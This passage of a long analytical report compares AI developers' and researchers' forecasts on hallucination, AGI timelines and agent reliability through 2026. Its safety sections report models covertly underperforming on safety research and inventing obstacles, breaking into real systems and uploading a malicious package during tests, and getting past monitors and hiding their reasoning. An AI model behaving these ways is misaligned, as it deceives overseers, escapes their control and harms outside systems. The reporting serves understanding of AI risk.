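This was a suspicion about the models of the time, not a forecast. The qualification about surprising errors matters to users because unpredictable errors can take more work to find, even when there are fewer of them. Suppose a human assistant makes 40 errors in 1,000 statements, all of them in the 100 statements that contain dates, while a model makes 20 errors that could be in any of its 1,000 statements. An editor who knows this can catch all of the assistant's errors by checking 100 statements, but has to check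 all 1,000 to catch the model's.

Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, had recently produced a false citation in a court filing for the company's defence against music publishers, and Anthropic's lawyers had to apologise.

### OpenAI's account of why hallucination persists

OpenAI traces hallucination to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text that nobody has labelled as true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess those that rarely or never appeared in its training text.

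Later training should remove these errors, but developers judge their models by tests that count only correct answers. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" scores nothing. Over thousands of questions, the guessing model scores higher.

We can work out when guessing pays. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct will on average score:

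p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and not answering scores zero, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is greater than k / (1 + k). If wrong answers lose no points, it should always guess. If they lose one point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if they lose three points, only when it is more than 75% sure. OpenAI wants the main tests to penalise confident errors more heavily than admissions of uncertainty.

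The company illustrates the problem with its two models' results on SimpleQA. The last two rows apply the formula's scoring to them, in points per 100 questions:

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs one point | −4 | −51 |

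The older model scores slightly higher if wrong answers aren't penalized and much lower if they are. The newer model made fewer false statements because it declined to answer over half of the questions, not because it had more knowledge, and it was still wrong on 54% of those it did answer. This is a real gain in factuality for someone who can look up the answer elsewhere, but little help otherwise.

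OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. It also says accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable. The company gave no date for a solution and says the timing depends partly on whether the designers of hundreds of tests change how they score answers, which no single developer controls.

### Forecasts of general capability

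Developers have been much more willing to give dates for AGI. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, though news outlets disagree about his previous figures.

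Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would test capability rather than reliability, since one success in many runs would arguably be enough to pass.

Kanchwala also mentions Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. That period ends between January 2027 and January 2028, so the forecast is too early to score. OpenAI uses a third definition of AGI, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, in September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were already talking about the arrival of AGI, a month before Hassabis said it was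 at least two years away.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects that if development continues on its current path, the next few years will bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. He also expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of developing their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He gives no date for AGI.

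Pachocki observes that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. For example, it is easier to check whether a program passes its tests than whether an agent handled a month of correspondence sensibly. If this pattern continues, reliability in open-ended work may lag behind the test scores that capability forecasts often rely on.

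### Safety problems that developers call unsolved

In the same essay, Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its models at maximum speed "for much longer". He describes two main methods of alignment training, each with a serious weakness.

In the first method, developers reward a model during training for behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. In the second, they build on the good behaviour a model has learned from human writing, for instance by training it on carefully chosen examples. If they then train it intensively to achieve difficult goals, it can learn to distort its apparently well-meaning reasoning to suit those goals.

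Because neither method is dependable, developers also need to check how models behave. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. The company rewards the results of this reasoning but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons:

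- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

He thinks these difficulties can be overcome, and he reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general. Few of the surveyed researchers were asked a similar question, but his view is a clear example of a developer expecting AI capabilities to improve faster than the means of checking them.

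A week later, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable group that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

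He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step.

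In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposed a pause and still believed that companies could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted this belief without arguing for it.

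### The interviews with 25 researchers

Researchers interviewed anonymously may speak more freely than executives, who speak for their companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* is based on anonymous interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profit organisations.

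Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen argued that it would make every other risk worse by speeding up progress in general, and 17 feared that regulators, institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

These proportions don't apply to AI researchers in general. The interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and eight at conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts, some from a fellowship programme in AI safety. The interviewers tried to include sceptics, but people who had thought about automated research were far more likely to be invited, and probably more likely to consider it important.

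Most participants expected AI to progress gradually from tools that help programmers to systems that do research on their own. They disagreed about how hard the last part would be. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

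Several of the obstacles are problems of reliability. Two participants thought that generating research ideas would be easy for AI but that telling good ideas from bad ones would be hard. A researcher at a leading company made a similar point, that once a model can evaluate its own answers, people will no longer have to check everything and their limited time will stop holding back the research.

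One professor's milestone was a system that writes 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct. If errors were independent, a system with a 50% chance of doing this would need an error rate of at most about one line in 14,400. This test is much stricter than those in most capability forecasts, which typically don't specify a required success rate.

The interviewers' counts are less exact than they look. Only one person identified the themes in the transcripts, and an AI system sorted participants into categories for the graphs. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly did.

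### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement on automated research. It lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Nolan (2026) reported a slightly higher number the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

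The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down rather than a pause.

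More than 1,000 employees signed their own names to a concern about losing control, but the number of signatories can't be used to estimate what share of company staff agree. People who disagreed had nothing to sign, and the statement doesn't report how many employees knew about it. If the companies had 20,000 eligible employees between them, for example, the signatories would make up about 6%, and the other 94% might have agreed, disagreed or never heard of it.

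Signing may also have taken less courage than it seems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and an employee whose chief scientist has already signed takes little risk by signing too.

Seventy-six signatories added personal comments. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce misuse and misalignment might not keep up with new models. Two Google researchers, Matthew Rahtz and Stephanie Chan, wrote that progress had been faster than they expected, repeatedly so in Chan's case.

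### Developers and surveyed researchers on the same subjects

Only a few of these statements are close enough to a survey question for a fair comparison. No survey included a question on whether governments should develop tools for controlling the pace of AI, so the petition has no counterpart. Pachocki's judgement that alignment isn't solved well enough also differs from ESPAI's question about how hard the problem is compared with others in AI. The table pairs each developer's statement with the closest survey result.

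| Subject | Source and date | Claim | Definition | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | OpenAI, September 2025 | "Stubbornly hard to fully solve" | Confident answers that aren't true | None given |
| Factuality | AAAI survey, 2024–25 | About 60% doubted a solution | No false statements; respondents also considered trustworthiness | "Soon" |
| Human-level AI | Dario Amodei, January 2025 | Expected | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027–28 |
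| Human-level AI | ESPAI, October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Every task done better and more cheaply than by human workers | Open |
| Human-level AI | Hassabis, October 2026 | Expected | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–29 |
| Human-level AI | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 50% by 2050, if the panel ever agrees that AGI exists | Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | Before 2100 |
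| Catastrophe | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Catastrophe | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 1% if progress by 2030 is slow, 5% if rapid | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2050 |

The developer and the researchers largely agreed on factuality by 2025. Suleyman and Altman made their optimistic forecasts in 2023, and no survey of researchers that year included the same question. The apparent disagreement between confident executives and doubtful academics may therefore be mostly due to the two-year gap between their statements.

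Developers expected human-level AI much earlier than surveyed researchers and experts did. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, the first year of Amodei's range. Hassabis's range is about two decades earlier than the middle date given by LEAP's experts, who answered only a few months before he did.

### Where developers are the more worried side

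Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who was leaving because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives. According to Axios, Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His estimate was at least twice what LEAP's median expert gave, even for a scenario of rapid progress, although LEAP's question covered a less extreme disaster and about 14 more years.

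Hubinger's estimate is one person's opinion, and someone who chose to work on alignment is likely to be more worried than most. It shows that some developers' staff are extremely worried, but not that the typical employee is. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, over a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, though not within ten years.

The interviewees who expressed little concern about automated research were mostly academics, while everyone interviewed from a leading company had engaged seriously with the subject. One academic said that most AI researchers don't even think about it. But Field's earlier survey found that industry staff were, if anything, slightly less concerned about catastrophe than academics. Those staff worked at all kinds of companies, so the greater concern may be limited to the few companies that build the most advanced models.

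Early dates would explain some of this worry, because they leave less time to develop dependable alignment methods.

### Access to unreleased models

Company researchers told the interviewers that they had watched progress up close and had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Repeatedly seeing fast progress could change how far ahead people are willing to extend a trend, though seeing new models a few months early cannot by itself explain a twenty-year difference in AGI forecasts.

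Recent results give this explanation some support. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. AI researchers and superforecasters had generally expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Events that the leaders predicted within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. If AGI likewise took one to three times as long as Hassabis forecast, it would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035, still well before LEAP's middle date.

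However, Todd compared forecasts of capability over short periods, and accuracy there may not carry over to AGI or to reliability. The executives' 2023 forecasts about hallucination were less accurate. Inside access can also reveal problems. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. An outsider who saw only the successes would overestimate how well the agents worked alone.

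### Commercial incentives

Some of the sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies that need investors have a reason to promise fast progress. Their suppliers have the same incentive. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has said that AI is "no longer hallucinating", a claim that The Decoder called simply untrue.

Warnings can also serve a company's interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits.

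If incentives can explain both promises and warnings, we cannot use them to decide which statements to discount. Statements that hurt the speaker's employer deserve more weight, such as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. In the interviews, company researchers expected a clear path to automated research even when they spoke anonymously, so public relations cannot fully explain that expectation, although the researchers may still have had a financial stake in success.

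Academics have their own incentives, which may make some of them sound more sceptical than they are. Interviewees said that academic culture rewards criticism, and that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk losing funding or looking like cranks.

### Selection of optimists

People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to join a company that is trying to build AGI. Company interviewees said that "deep believers" often moved from academia to these companies. The four participants who had left leading companies had mixed views. We might expect this if some doubters leave, but four people are too few to establish a pattern. Coxon, by contrast, left because he expected the technology to become too powerful to control.

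Researchers cannot separate selection from experience by interviewing people only once. They would have to ask the same people before and after they joined a company. If people already expected early dates when they arrived, selection would be the better explanation. If their expected dates moved earlier afterwards, the better explanation would be access or the influence of colleagues.

### Different definitions

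Definitions explain much of the dispute over Suleyman's forecast, since a model that is wrong 20% of the time has largely eliminated hallucination by his reported standard but not by Marcus's. Definitions could also explain the whole gap between Hassabis and LEAP's experts on AGI. In the 2023 ESPAI, the same population of researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of human-level AI, a difference more than three times as large as that gap. LEAP's definition also limits cost and requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Hassabis's mentions neither.

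The form of a forecast also affects the date it gives. Hassabis gave a range of years without a probability, while LEAP's experts gave the year by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, assuming that the panel ever agrees it exists. For example, someone might think AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within three years of October 2026 and spread the other 60% evenly over the following fifty years. That person could honestly name 2026 to 2029 as the most likely period, but would give AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2038.

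## How expectations compare with measured progress

Some past forecasts about AI had definitions and deadlines clear enough for us to compare them with what happened. Nearly all were about capability. Forecasts of reliability are rarer, and most of their deadlines are still ahead, so we can only compare them with how reliable AI systems were in late 2026.

### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each of the next four years. Three of the benchmarks measure capability. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level, and Something Something v2 contains short videos of actions that a system has to recognise.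 The fourth, Adversarial CIFAR-10, measures robustness by having a system sort small photographs into categories after an adversary has slightly altered them to cause mistakes.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
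| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Capability improved faster than forecast on all three tests, while robustness improved more slowly than forecast. The forecasters had considered the MATH and MMLU results almost impossible, but the other two results were within the range they had thought plausible. Robustness fell short of its forecast by 3.8 points on one image recognition test, which is only weak evidence that robustness lags behind capability in general.

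The MATH error was so large partly by chance. A single model, Minerva, raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published the result on the day of the deadline. One day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. Still, the forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected them that soon.

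Most of the forecasters were not AI researchers. Steinhardt recruited them through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. The platform also limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, but it gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% by 2026.

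Steinhardt argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had thought the forecasts for MATH were aggressive, even though he considered himself more optimistic about the pace of progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do. His argument is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal because nobody had collected researchers' forecasts in advance.

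A year later, Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) took a more favourable view of experts. The best MATH score had risen to 69.6%, slightly below the middle of the forecast he had published in July 2022. A crowd forecast from the website Metaculus was about as good as his. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again, and the result was far outside their range.

He also judged that AI experts in a separate tournament were doing better than the superforecasters there. He thought the experts he had doubted the year before had been giving casual opinions in hallways, while the tournament experts gave formal forecasts with some incentive to be right. ESPAI falls somewhere in between, because its respondents give exact probabilities but spend about 15 minutes on the whole survey and receive nothing extra for accuracy.

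### The 2022 tournament

The tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology made forecasts in 2022. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

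| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 20% probability are not rare, so none of the experts' answers was unreasonable by itself, but the errors all went in the same direction. If the four results had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would occur, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. The results were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

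The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture, so their caution didn't extend to all technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the typical individual did worse than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but it didn't clearly beat that rule.

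The institute also found no correlation between short-range accuracy and opinions about long-term risks. This is discouraging for its plan to use LEAP's early questions to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. However, the comparison used just 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

None of the four AI results was about reliability. The Olympiad question, for example, required a system to reach the gold-medal standard, but not to do so every time.

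### ESPAI and LEAP milestones

The first ESPAI, in 2016, covered 32 narrow milestones, and respondents' predictions were much too late for some and too early for others. Respondents gave even odds that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2050. AI systems did so in 2025. Respondents also expected AI to write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade by 2026, which language models could arguably do by 2023. But they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, and no robot could by then.

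In these examples, AI systems reached milestones in text and mathematics earlier than expected and physical milestones later. These are only a few of the 32 milestones, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts were overall. Several of the others are hard to judge because a system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

LEAP's experts have also been surprised. In the summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. A 20% forecast therefore receives a Brier score of 0.64, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. This is only one question, but forecasts for MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad erred in the same direction.

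### Why time horizons are shorter at 80% success

METR introduced time horizons in a 2025 paper to express AI capability in terms of human work. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer, and find the task length at which this chance is 50%.

METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. We can write the chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes as:

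P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P(t) to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and much shorter if β is small.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio is about 5.5, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. That is far outside the range where the curve is well tested, but it gives an idea of how little of GPT-5's work a user could have left unchecked.

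If every step of a task had the same independent chance of error, the 50% horizon would be only about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The measured ratio is larger, partly because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. A model may always complete one three-hour task and always fail another. The 80% horizon therefore depends on both how consistent a model is and how many kinds of task it can do, so a longer one doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more consistent.

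*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from November 2026. On mostly software tasks, the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon varies between models. At GPT-5's ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour. At that ratio of about 14, the 27-hour model's 80% horizon would be about two hours.

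The 80% horizon has also grown quickly, from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview by May 2026. It doubled about every three months, though METR revised its set of tasks during that period. LEAP's experts were probably too cautious again in expecting 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

Reliability by this measure may be improving about as fast as capability while remaining behind it. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and GPT-5's curve, models would reach an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about nine months after reaching 50%, and a 99% success rate about two and a half years after reaching 50%. These estimates assume that the trend continues and that the curve keeps its shape, neither of which is certain.

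### How exact the horizons are

Long time horizons are hard to measure because the tests include few long tasks, and often no human has completed those. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, after only one new model, she thought this was much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original median. But METR measured it on harder tasks, so her forecast may still have been too low for the tasks she had in mind.

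*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves changed much more. If the human times had a systematic error as large as the variation between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

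Some doublings of the time horizon also represent more progress than others. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes recent growth more impressive than the growth up to 2024. Comparisons between 50% and 80% horizons are also affected, because a slightly stricter success rate can shorten the horizon a great deal where difficulty hardly changes with task length.

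### Performance on real work

METR's headline figures come from tasks that a computer can check. Developers have begun to publish results for the work their own staff give to agents, as OpenAI did in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

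Success on 46% of these tasks implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the company data with METR-style horizons estimated from general benchmark scores. The estimated 80% horizon for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours. Naam's central figures for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, or 133 and 177 times shorter.

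The conversion probably exaggerates the gap, because 26.7 hours is far above the two to five hours that METR's own ratios suggest. Comparing models of equal ability, Naam finds smaller ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam's critics pointed out that some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down even if reliability were rising fast. The data are good evidence that the horizons from tests don't transfer directly to office work, but poor evidence of how fast agents are improving at that work.

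Other results from 2026 also suggest that real work is harder. The research group Epoch AI gave six models its own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra …*). In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR concluded that the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

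The November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But within a year, the best models had improved at designing evaluations from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". The results fit Pachocki's observation that training improves measurable abilities fastest, but they also show that other abilities are improving.

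### Consistency on easy questions

A model may also fail at a simple task it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people can answer, in 136 families of four closely related questions. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

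The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model could try several times and needed to succeed only once, all five scored 100%. When it had to be right on every try and every related question, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. The gap was much wider for some other models. One got at least 98.5% of the groups of related questions right when allowed several tries, but only 18.6% when it had to be right every time.

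Some of this fall comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has an 89% chance of doing that, so a score of 86% doesn't necessarily mean the leading models are unusually erratic.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable on easy questions than they are. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models from early 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries, which excluded the many simple questions that these models always answered correctly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

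For agents, Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures of reliability to 14 models and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. 80% horizons have grown fast, but they can grow because agents learn to do new tasks as well as because agents become more reliable, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The study dates from early 2026, so it doesn't cover the models METR tested in November.

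False statements and deliberate attacks also remained problems in 2026, although Casper and Mindermann report progress on both.

### Safety failures in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

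Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. dprkay (2026) reports in *dprkay's Shortform* that OpenAI had a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July, during a test of hacking skills. These were failures of both people and models. The models could complete the attacks but didn't adjust when conditions differed from what they had been told, which is a failure of robustness in the broad sense. Nobody has published how many tests ran without such an incident, so we can't calculate a failure rate.

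In November, OpenAI reported a different kind of unreliability in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, but about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap. Astra didn't mention that it was doing worse work, and staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

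The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But a user who receives poor work without an explanation can't tell whether the model is unable or unwilling to do better. Capability tests have the same problem, because a low score may not show what a model can do.

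In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) two of the trends Pachocki had described: advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models also more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions when the institute told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures. The institute measured what models could do when instructed, so its results don't show how often they would evade monitors on their own.

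### Which expectations the evidence supports

| Expectation | Evidence by early December 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016: AI matches the best Putnam entrants by about 2050 | AI did so in 2025 | About 25 years too late |
| ESPAI 2016: robots fold laundry like shop staff by about 2022 | No robot could by then | Too early |
| LEAP 2025: 20% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Too cautious |
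| ESPAI 2023: AI in 2043 finds unexpected ways to achieve goals (82% thought this likely) | Models broke into real systems during tests | Already true in 2026 |
| ESPAI 2023: users in 2028 are unlikely to know the true reasons for AI's choices | Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide | Supported so far, but not yet due |
| AAAI 2024–25: about 60% doubted that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved | False statements and inconsistent behaviour persist | Supported if "soon" meant within two years |
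| AAAI 2024–25: scaling is unlikely to produce AGI | No deadline or agreed test | Too vague to score |
| LEAP 2025: 35% of experts will call hallucination a serious limitation | The panel decides at the end of 2030 | Not yet due |

The clearest error was that researchers, superforecasters and other professional forecasters repeatedly underestimated progress in AI's mathematical and language capabilities. The 2023 forecast dates for programming and mathematics were therefore probably too late. Forecasters' record on robots is different, so this error doesn't justify moving every forecast earlier.

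ESPAI's respondents were pessimistic about explanation, and the evidence for their view is stronger than it was in 2023. By 2026, even developers with full access to their own models could not always tell why a model had done poor work. A new method could still change this before 2028. Nobody has measured how often typical products correctly explain their own behavior.

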